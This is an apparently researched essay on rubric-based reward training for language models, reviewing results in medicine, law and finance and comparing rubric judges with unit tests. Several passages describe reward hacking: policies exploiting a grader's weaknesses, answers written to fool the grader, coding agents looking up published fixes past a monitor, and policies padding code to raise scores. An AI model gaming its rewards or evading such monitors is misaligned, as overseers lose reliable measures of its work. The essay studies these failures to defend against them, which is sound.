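Despite these weaknesses, models trained with rubric rewards have scored higher than their starting models in nearly every published experiment. How much a higher score means depends on how the answers were graded. If the training judge also grades the test, it can reward the same mistakes again. A different language model is less likely to do so, though it may share some of the judge's weaknesses. An answer key is much harder to exploit, but it covers only part of what makes a memo good. The most convincing evidence would come from lawyers or bankers who graded answers without knowing which model wrote them.

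### The first results, in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, separately on their roughly 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric-trained policies scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than policies trained on a plain grade from 1 to 10. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20.0% to 26.2% would be a 31% gain.

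The plain grade is a weak baseline because its judge had no reference answer, while the model that wrote the rubrics did. When the judge also saw the reference answer, the rubrics' lead shrank to what the researchers call "small but consistent gains".

GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also graded the HealthBench answers. The rubric-trained policies had not seen the physicians' criteria, but they had learned during training what this judge accepts, so any vague wording that earned credit then could earn it again in the test. The same judge trained the baseline policies, but this doesn't remove the problem, because they learned what earns a high overall grade, whereas the rubric-trained policies learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts as meeting a written criterion, and HealthBench scores answers against written criteria. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

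The GPQA-Diamond result is less exposed to this problem. Software compared the option the policy chose with the answer key, and GPT-4o checked whether the answer contained the correct option if the software couldn't find a choice. Persuasive writing therefore had little opportunity to affect the score. The researchers also averaged ten runs with the options shuffled. But the test doesn't show whether the policy's explanations improved, and the gain is modest. On a baseline of 35%, for example, a relative gain of 7% would be about 2.5 points.

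Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical comparison with three versions of the open model Qwen as the judge. The rubric reward beat the plain grade with all three, but by only 0.8 and 0.1 points with two of them and by 4.7 points with the third. The margin with GPT-4o-mini was 2.6 points. If GPT-4o-mini also scored these policies, as it did in the main experiment, the rubric's advantage does not depend entirely on using the same judge in training and testing.

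As another baseline, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert answers directly. It scored 20.4% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 35.9% for a model rewarded using model-written rubrics based on reference answers. This comparison is relevant to any bank or law firm with a stock of good memos, because grading against good answers may teach a model more than copying them. However, only the rubric-trained model had a chance to learn what the judge tends to score highly.

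Later work in science has produced much larger gains in rubric scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters to raise a policy's score on Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters took 10.7 times as long to grade and produced a policy that scored 0.594. The policies and tests differ, but the contrast with a 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is a reason not to assume that knowledge rises as much as rubric scores do.

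*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, provides more evidence from tests with answer keys. They derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B. The judge had access to supporting material that the model did not. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and outscored the original model on two mathematics tests and two versions of GPQA. None of the test questions came from the training documents, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to get high scores from the judge.

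### Surge AI's results

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of their office-work prompts with expert-written rubrics. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the reward was the share of criteria that an answer met. On prompts held out from the same collection, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about sixty times as many, scored 73.9% without this training.

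Matching the larger model on this test does not show that the small model is its equal in general, because the held-out prompts came from the same experts and procedure as the training prompts, and apparently had the same judge. The result also comes from a single training run, and the researchers advise trusting the rough size of the gains more than the exact figures.

Benchmarks from other organisations are more informative. On *AdvancedIF*, which has its own rubrics and judge, the share of tasks on which the policy met every criterion rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, the pass rate rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The largest gain there was in remembering instructions from earlier in the conversation, where the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7% even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of twenty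 requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several messages.

In another experiment, GLM 4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters, was trained as an agent in CoreCraft, a simulated company where it handled customer-support work with the company's tools and records. It went through the training tasks once, with rubric rewards from GPT-5-mini.

| Test | Before | After |
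|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel (calling several software functions) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last three tests were not part of the training, and they rely largely on programs that check the agent's actions or their results. Toolathlon includes jobs far removed from customer support, such as managing servers and grading coursework. The share of its tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. This is good evidence that the agent became more capable and did not just learn its judge's weaknesses.

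The result is weaker evidence for expert rubrics specifically, because practice with tools might have helped GLM 4.6 under any sensible reward. All four researchers work for Surge AI, which uses their conclusion, that expert rubrics are worth the cost, as a sales argument. To check for reward hacking, they read a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline, but people with less to gain should repeat that check.

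### Law: tests with known answers

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Chinese universities, is the most detailed experiment in law. It divided the quality of a legal answer into style, content and reasoning, and trained a separate Qwen3-8B policy for each. For content, a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on four elements: the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision. Unlike the criteria in the loan rubric, these four were the same for every question.

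Five models answered each question, the judge scored the answers against a rubric, and the researchers paired better answers with worse ones. They trained a reward model on these pairs, as in RLHF but with rubric scores in place of human preferences, and used it to score the policy's answers in GRPO. They did not use the rubric scores directly as the reward because answers of different quality often received the same score.

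For comparison, they trained another policy with a reward that checked only the final answer. Both policies started from the same model, which had already learned to imitate high-scoring answers. The test had 3,000 questions with known answers:

| Task | Before GRPO | Final-answer reward | Rubric-derived reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant statutes | 75.45 | 80.45 | 78.64 |
| Predicting the criminal charge | 49.85 | 48.67 | 54.77 |
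| Predicting the length of sentence | 46.80 | 47.60 | 56.70 |
| Analysing a case | 49.20 | 51.80 | 53.40 |
| Calculating a sum of money | 81.80 | 75.80 | 89.80 |
| Average | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |

The rubric-derived reward raised the average by 6 points, while the final-answer reward barely changed it. On the 500 calculation questions, training with the rubric-derived reward led to 40 more correct answers than before GRPO, and training with the final-answer reward led to 30 fewer. Cai and colleagues argue that a final-answer reward can't teach the steps because it doesn't depend on how the policy reached its answer. The rubric-derived reward's advantage is striking because the test measured final answers, which should have favoured the final-answer reward.

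The legal rubric may not explain all of the improvement, however. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues used several scoring methods to pick the best of five answers to each question. Their own reward model averaged 66.32 and the rubric alone 60.27, but Skywork, an existing general-purpose reward model that does not use their rubric, averaged 68.04. Training the policy with Skywork might have worked just as well, but they did not try it.

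The results for reasoning were also much weaker. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, scored the reasoning policy at 55.99 before GRPO and 56.40 after. Cai and colleagues tested only Chinese law.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) isolates the effect of a rubric more directly. It trains a model to predict the outcomes of Chinese court cases, with up to ten searches before answering. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, identifies what each search is meant to establish, selects the matching rubric and scores the query. The Vanguard researchers also graded search queries, but *LegalEvolver* uses real legal cases. Removing the rubric reward lowered the method's four scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, while removing all reinforcement learning lowered them by 1.5 to 4.3 points. The rubrics may therefore account for about half of the small gain from reinforcement learning.

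Scale AI trained Qwen3-4B on 51 American legal cases using a rubric for legal analysis, then tested whether the model could name the winning side in other cases. Its accuracy rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for the much larger GPT-4.1.

Scale describes a test set of 41 cases, but these percentages correspond to 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. The model gained three cases and leads GPT-4.1 by one, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The rubric also rewarded naming the right winner, and Scale doesn't report a run that rewarded only that. Scale also claims that a similar model, which decides whether transactions are taxable, beat other models with about 98% accuracy, but it doesn't report their scores or the number of test cases.

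*Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a related reward. It combines a check of the final answer and its format with a single score of 0, 1 or 2 that a model gives for legal validity, so the paper doesn't test a rubric with separate criteria.

### Law: long tasks graded by a model

The largest runs in law come from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. The training tasks resemble those in Harvey's benchmark LAB, which call for a finished memo or contract. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes a run in which the firm Applied Compute trained the open model GLM-5.1. On 180 test tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, and the share of tasks with every criterion met rose from 5.9% (about 11 tasks) to 12.6% (about 23). The final test was graded by GPT-5 Mini, which the two companies had chosen as a grader cheap enough to use in training too. Applied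 Compute repeated the grading three times and averaged the results, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

Before training, the companies compared the verdicts of possible graders with those of two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 Mini matched the stronger models' shared verdicts more than 97% of the time. But the comparison left out every criterion on which those two models disagreed, and it did not include lawyers' verdicts.

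Harvey's account of what the policy learned is more informative than the scores. The test had about 10,000 criteria, so the gain is roughly 600 criteria. The policy met another 185 because it learned to save a finished document every time, 243 because it stopped rounding figures and making similar errors of precision, and 70 because it invented less. A law firm would value all of these improvements, but saving a document is closer to competent use of software than to the "real legal competence" that Harvey sees in the results.

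Harvey's next model had a more independent test. The *Tenet Research Preview* describes two months of training on about 1,750 legal tasks, with an average of 50 criteria each. Training started from Kimi K3, and Kimi 2.6 judged the answers. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect score. When several answers nearly tied, the judge graded them again to reduce noise.

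Fireworks AI, which supplied the training software, gives the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, every criterion met | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, every criterion met | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Redline Bench (contract negotiation) | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| APEX Agents (corporate law) | 58.8% | 74.0% |

The 15-point gain on APEX Agents overstates the effect of training. Harvey ran Tenet with its own software for reading and searching files, and that software raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% without any of the added training. Training added the remaining 6.5 points. For LAB, Harvey tested Tenet itself but took Kimi K3's score from another company, Vals. LAB Contracts has only 50 test tasks, so a 2-point gain represents a single task.

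APEX Agents used Gemini 3 Flash as its grader, so this gain doesn't depend on the judge used to train Tenet. The evaluation is still only partly independent, because Mercor created the benchmark and also helped Harvey build its training data. Harvey says Tenet never saw the benchmark in training.

Tenet improved much less at answering questions that don't come with a folder of files. On the hard part of PRBench, its score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a statistically insignificant gain. On LegalBench and two sets of contract questions with known answers, the companies claim only that performance held steady. Tenet seems to have got better at long assignments without learning much more law.

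Models trained to imitate recorded attempts can also do well on these tasks. In a separate experiment on LAB, Fireworks AI used reinforcement learning to raise Kimi K2.6's average score from 0.863 to 0.886. It reports that a version trained by imitation met every criterion on 15 of 100 tasks, one more than Claude Opus 4.7. Fireworks AI used a different measure for each method, so the results don't show which worked better.

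### Finance and tax

Evidence from finance is much more limited. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trains a model to give open-ended business advice, using another language model's grades as the reward. Because the trained model may simply adapt to the grader's preferences, the paper adds an audit that doesn't use the grader. The audit estimates how much a given action would change the outcome for a particular kind of client (the conditional average treatment effect). The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it combines a model of the outcomes with a model of who took which action, and remains valid if either model is right.

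The paper reports that the trained model outperformed commercial ones under this audit. An audit based on outcomes is attractive in finance because records often show what clients did and what happened next. But it can mislead if something missing from the records affected both the clients' actions and the outcomes. For example, firms with cautious managers might be more likely both to seek a waiver early and to survive for other reasons.

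The best-known claim in tax comes from OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which let customers train OpenAI's models with their own graders. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported that Accordance AI had improved accuracy on complex tax analysis by 39% and that Harvey had improved the extraction of legal citations by 20%. OpenAI was reporting on a service it sold, and customers could use a program as the grader, so these results are not necessarily evidence for rubrics.

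OpenAI was cautious about using reinforcement fine-tuning for the tasks that most need rubrics. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends the method for unambiguous tasks and advises customers to check whether experts working independently reach the same answer. Experts would agree on the leverage ratio in the loan memo, but they might not agree on the choice between a waiver and new equity.

OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service and withdrawing the graders. According to the June 2026 version of its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, new customers could no longer join, and existing ones could start training jobs only for the coming months. In May, Microsoft still offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini on its cloud service, with GPT-5 in a private preview. A developer who wants more control can train an open model, as Harvey did.

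### The evidence by evaluator

| Who or what graded the test | Outside finance and law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge | Gunjal and colleagues on HealthBench; probably Mehta and colleagues on their own prompts | Harvey with GLM-5.1 |
| Another language model | Mehta and colleagues on *AdvancedIF* and MultiChallenge | Harvey with Tenet on APEX Agents; Cai and colleagues on reasoning |
| A known answer or a program | Gunjal and colleagues on GPQA-Diamond; Bhattarai and colleagues; Mehta and colleagues on tool use | Cai and colleagues on content; *LegalEvolver*; Scale AI |
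| Practitioners who don't know which model wrote the answer | None found | None found |

Law has results in every group except the last. Its clearest gains on questions with known answers come from Chinese law, and its gains on long professional documents were all measured by a model's grades. Nobody has yet shown that a policy with higher rubric scores also writes memos that lawyers prefer.

No finance results belong to the known-answer group either. The Vanguard policy was tested on questions with known answers, but they covered general knowledge, not finance. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* reports a judge's grades and a statistical audit, but the audit fits none of the four groups. Plesner and colleagues' finance tasks were also graded by rubric.

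The companies that sell this training could afford a blind test. Harvey could have attorneys compare answers in pairs, as JudgmentBench did. The attorneys would read memos from Kimi K3 and Tenet, written using the same search software and with the names removed, and choose which they would rather send to a client.

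## How far the analogy with unit tests holds

Higher scores after training don't make a rubric equivalent to a test suite. Their main difference is easiest to see when the claim that they are alike is stated mathematically.

### The special-case claim

Gunjal and colleagues write the rubric reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it does not. With one criterion of weight 1, r equals c₁, which is the RLVR reward if a program supplies c₁.

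The algebra is correct, but the symbol cⱼ stands for two different things. In the definition, it is a "binary correctness function", a fact about the answer. In training, it is the score GPT-4o-mini assigns. If GPT-4o-mini marks a loan memo as stating a cure period when the memo states none, the formula uses 1 instead of the correct 0.

Later papers distinguish whether a criterion is met from whether a judge says it is. Mahmoud and colleagues set the value to 1 when a criterion "is judged to hold", and call the combined score a proxy objective. Plesner and colleagues label each verdict with the judge that gave it. They also define an "oracle", an imaginary judge that is always right, and treat all real judges, including human experts, as approximations of it.

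The reward used in training is therefore

r̂ = (w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + w_k ĉ_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where ĉⱼ is the judge's estimate of cⱼ. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion whose estimate is always right. Having only one criterion is the less important half of that condition.

A test run meets the condition if the criterion is "the program passes these tests", but not if it is "the program is correct", because the leap-year suite approves a wrong program every time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: item-sampling error, where the listed criteria differ from what the task requires, and rating error, where the judge's verdict on a criterion differs from the truth. Rubric-based grading has both. The SWE-bench audits found plenty of item-sampling error in test suites too,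 but running a test involves almost no rating error.

The special case also treats a whole test suite as one criterion. If each test were a separate criterion with equal weight, the formula would give the pass-rate reward, not the all-pass reward that repair tasks normally use. Pass-rate rewards did not reliably improve code models, so the success of reinforcement learning in code supports adding up criteria less strongly than it appears to from the formula.

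### Adding a test and adding a criterion

If a test for the year 2000 is added to the leap-year suite, the program that lacks the 400-year rule fails every time. The added test takes one more short execution. Under the all-pass rule, any program that failed the old suite still fails after a test is added. An extra test does harm only if it checks for something the task doesn't require.

Adding a unit test that every program passes doesn't change their ranking, but adding a rubric criterion that every memo meets can, because each criterion gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose all sixteen memos in a group state the cure period. A perfect judge gives each one the 5 points for C3, so C3 doesn't affect their ranking. A judge that overlooks the period one time in ten will wrongly deny at least one memo the points in 81% of such groups, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81. GRPO then treats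 that memo as worse than equally good ones.

A longer rubric can give a less noisy score, because independent errors partly cancel. If the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong and all criteria have equal weight, the standard deviation of the score's error is 0.13 with 5 criteria and 0.07 with 18. But a difference between two memos on a single criterion changes the score by up to 0.20 in the short rubric and only 0.06 in the long one, which is less than the standard deviation of the error. A long rubric therefore gives a better estimate of overall quality but is less likely to reveal one decisive difference, unless that criterion has a large weight.

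Systematic errors don't cancel, and each new criterion may give the policy another one to exploit.

### Rubrics and tests on the same patches

Researchers can apply both a rubric and a good test suite to the same coding task, as Scale AI did in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. For each SWE-bench Verified problem, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project as it stood before the fix, without access to the hidden tests or the official solution. It then wrote four kinds of criteria, covering whether the edits were small and well placed, whether the patch did what the issue asked, whether it avoided damage such as weakened tests, and whether the code would behave properly when run. GPT-5 read each patch and graded it against the criteria without running any code.

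Two open models each wrote sixteen patches per problem, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of problems for which the selected patch passed the hidden tests.

| Basis for selecting the patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A judge's overall opinion | 37.1% | 50.2% |
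| Rubric written by the agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the agent's own tests by 5 to 7 points, which suggests that a model without any tests to start from does better writing a rubric than writing tests. Tests the model writes have to run in the project's environment and also tell good patches from bad ones, and they can fail at either. The result doesn't show that rubrics are better than tests, because the developers' tests decided which patches counted as solutions.

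The researchers measured agreement by how often a passing patch outscored a failing one. The figure was 0.886 for Qwen3-32B's patches, where 0.5 is chance. Gerek and colleagues at the software company Faros AI tested a version of the method on 7,291 patches from fifteen systems, comparing patches only within the same task, and got an average of 0.826. The within-task figure is more relevant to training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The rubric ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. It did no better than chance on 9%, where using it as a reward would have taught the policy nothing or the wrong thing, if the tests were right.

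The rubrics more often scored failing patches too high than passing patches too low. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, while 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. The rubrics also worked better when the correct patches resembled the official fix (0.872) than when they were written differently (0.763). This could be because some criteria were too specific, like C4 in the loan rubric, or because a model had memorized the official fix from its training data.

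Partial credit seems to reflect real differences between failing patches. Those that passed none of the tests for the bug averaged 0.474, and those that passed some averaged 0.719. GRPO could use these differences when every patch in a group fails. But criteria about avoiding damage barely separated good patches from bad ones (0.583), because a patch can leave the rest of the project intact without fixing anything. Memo D earned its credit for avoided errors in the same way.

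When tests and rubrics disagree about a patch, either can be wrong. In one issue, a user reported that the web framework Django crashed on an out-of-range year. Thirteen of the fifteen patches extended an existing handler to catch the error and return the text already used for other malformed dates. All fifteen failed because the tests required the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue, but nine of them got a perfect rubric score.

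In a case from Scale AI's study, a program crashed when saving a chart that contained a smaller inset chart. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and the tests passed. The patch lost points on the rubric because the program could no longer position the inset correctly.

The rubrics also failed in ways that tests would not. A patch with a malformed line that stopped the whole package from loading scored 0.943. In another task, four patches made the same effective change to one default setting and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

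Scale AI had GPT-5 classify the disagreements between tests and rubrics on 100 problems. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, 54% of the failed criteria reflected a substantial concern, such as a missed root cause. The other 46% were redundant, mistaken or too specific. GPT-5 assigned these labels, so they are only a rough guide. One rubric that Scale AI published restricts edits to lines 1218 to 1230 of a file, which is as arbitrary as a test that requires a function name not given in the problem.

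Neither study trained a policy with its rubrics, so the patches had not adapted to the judge.

### The two methods side by side

| | Unit tests | Rubric with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| What each item checks | What the code does on a chosen input | Whether the text fits a written statement |
| Repeatability | Almost always the same verdict, apart from flaky tests | 4.8% of verdicts on code patches changed over five runs, 9% on financial reports over three |
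| Source of truth | A developer's expectations, often based on one solution | An expert's or a model's idea of a good answer |
| Coverage | Only the inputs that the author chose | Only the points that the author listed |
| Typical false positive | A program that fails on an untested input | An answer that hints at the required content, or adds a false claim that no criterion covers |
| Typical false negative | Correct code with a different name or return value | Sound advice that the author did not expect |
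| Cost per verdict | About $0.001 per patch | $0.003 to $0.005 per patch for the whole rubric |
| Finding a faulty item | Run the tests on the broken and repaired code, then review surprising results | Score a trusted answer, then change it and see whether the verdict changes |
| Repairing it | Change the test or the instruction | Reword, reweight or remove the criterion |

The usual view of how programs and learned scores differ is wrong, or at least incomplete, about repeatability, cost and repair. *What Broke & Why* gives this view, which is that a program returns the same score every time, "instantly and for nearly free", while a learned score is only an approximation.

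Scores varied more with the rubric than with the judge. When Gerek and colleagues had the same judge grade the same patches five times, the standard deviation of a patch's score was 0.020. When they had the same model write three separate rubrics for each task, it was 0.081, about four times as large. All the answers in a GRPO group share a rubric, so this variation doesn't add noise within the group, but a different rubric could have pushed the policy in a different direction. Letting the judge reason for longer made its verdicts less repeatable, with 6.9% of them changing, and used about ten times as many tokens. The experiment didn't show which setting was more accurate.

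Judging can also be cheaper than testing. In Scale AI's experiment, the agent wrote tests for about $0.50 per problem and a rubric for about $0.25. Running the tests then cost $0.001 per patch, including the sandbox, and applying the rubric cost $0.003. At those prices, the tests become cheaper overall only after about 127 patches per problem, or eight rounds of sixteen rollouts.

Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 medical answers costs $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. On PRBench's finance and law tasks, training with Gemma as the judge produced 87% to 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge tested. Direct evidence from finance and law is scarce, and this experiment used frontier models to grade the results on only 53 to 55 tasks per field. It included no controlled repeats and no dedicated test for reward hacking. Training with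 the weakest judge made the smallest medical policy worse. Still, the cost of grading looks like a minor obstacle compared with the cost of the expert's time. The $2,000 that Mercor's chief executive mentioned for one legal task would pay for Gemma to grade more than four million medical answers.

Faulty tests are harder to find than is usually assumed. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team keeps a test suite only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. A suite can meet both conditions and still test something the instruction didn't ask for, so the team had a language model compare the tests with the instruction. The best version of this check scored 81 out of 100 against human labels on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Checking the tests therefore requires a judgment that can be wrong, much as applying a rubric criterion does.

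Rubric authors can borrow some habits from software. Gerek and colleagues scored the 500 official fixes with their rubrics, and 47 scored below 0.5. Each low score points to a bad criterion, a wrong verdict or a flaw in the fix, and a person can find out which. *Reward Engine* (2026) accepts a repair to its reward only if the repaired version still handles a growing collection of earlier cases correctly. A bank could keep memos A to E with agreed verdicts and regrade them whenever someone rewords a criterion.

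### Using a program and a judge on one task

A semi-verifiable task can combine the two methods. For C1, a language model can find the leverage ratio that the memo reports, and a program can compare it with 420 / 115, allowing for rounding. C3 works the same way with the number of days in the cure period. These two criteria account for 15 of the loan rubric's 26 positive points. C4 still needs a judge, because a program can't distinguish a memo that advises a waiver from one that only mentions it.

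*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, assigns each criterion to one of these routes. The extractor, the model that finds the value in the answer, is not shown the correct value because it might copy it. The program must also check a value stated in the answer, not an opinion formed by the extractor. Suppose the memo only calls the covenant "an area of concern" and the extractor returns "breach: yes" for C2. A program could confirm that this is right, but it would add nothing, because the extractor has already made the judgement.

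The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three collections of questions about images. Compared with ordinary RLVR, their method raised the average score over fifteen benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The model scored 73.5 before this training. The benchmarks cover mathematics, charts, scanned documents and photographs, but not financial or legal advice. The method also changed the aggregation rule and used a specially trained judge, so combining programs with a judge may account for only part of these small gains.

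A separate audit isolates the program's contribution. The researchers made 1,000 deliberately bad answers and measured how often the grader gave credit that they didn't deserve:

| Type of bad answer | With program checks | Without program checks |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

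On ordinary answers, accuracy was 95.0% with the checks and 95.3% without them, so a developer who tested only ordinary answers would have seen no benefit.

Using a program did not remove rating error. On answers written to fool the grader, criteria with a program check were wrongly credited 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria that went to the judge. Even if the program compares two numbers correctly, its verdict can be wrong if the extractor supplies a number that the answer never gave. Letting the extractor see the correct value raised the rate from 21.4% to 27.6%. A bank could avoid the extractor by making the policy enter the ratio in a labelled field. But the policy could then enter 3.65 in the field and use 3.36 in the memo's advice, so a judge would still have to read the text.

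Developers also have to decide how to combine the two kinds of verdict. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises against weighted sums in which judged points can make up for failed execution, and recommends using execution as a gate. Memo C would pass a gate on the ratio because it states 3.65 correctly. The gate on C5 would stop it, but a judge decides whether a memo meets C5.

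*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments will respond, takes a looser approach. It combines a judge's rubric score with the result of a programmatic check in a ratio of 9 to 1, and describes the check as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. If those are weights within one score, failing the check lowers the score by a tenth of the maximum, which high marks from the judge could easily outweigh.

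The range of things a program can check matters as much as the program's weight in the reward. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the code checks cover length, keywords, formatting and similar surface features, but cannot verify facts or reasoning. Code can check more in finance, where it can recalculate many of the important numbers from the documents.

In code, developers are supplementing tests with checks on the agent's behaviour. The Qwen team's monitor reviews the agent's commands, file edits and network access, and penalises suspicious behaviour such as looking up the published fix. A language model regularly reads new attempts to find tricks the monitor misses. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed the tests with such behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without it rose from 40.2% to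 60.5%. The same monitor produced these figures, so undetected cheating could account for some of the improvement.

Execution can also supply evidence for the judge. For web pages, the Qwen team compared judges given only static material, such as screenshots and source code, with one also given recordings of a program clicking through the page. Policies trained with the static judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The judge with the recordings did not reward this, and training with it led to better test results. Similarly, a program could change the interest rate in a spreadsheet financial model, recalculate the sheet and give the judge the results.

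In law, a program can look up a cited case's name, court and year, and refuse credit if the case doesn't exist. It can also check that a quoted sentence appears in the judgment word for word. If the database has gaps, the program would reject some real cases, so a person should review a sample of the rejections.

Neither check shows that the case supports the point it is cited for. *Glik v. Cunniffe*, which PRBench's New Hampshire rubric requires, is a real decision about a man who filmed police officers in a public park. An answer could cite it for the claim that police may never enter a house without a warrant, and the lookup would still succeed. If the reward depended only on whether the case exists, the policy could learn to cite real cases for claims they don't support, and a client would find those citations harder to spot than invented cases.

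To check whether a cited passage supports a claim, the program could retrieve the passage and give it to the judge along with the claim, so the judge wouldn't have to rely on its memory of the case. The mismatch would be obvious for the claim about warrants. It would be less obvious for the defence in New Hampshire, where the man filmed the officer at his own house, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about how far a ruling about a public park helps him.
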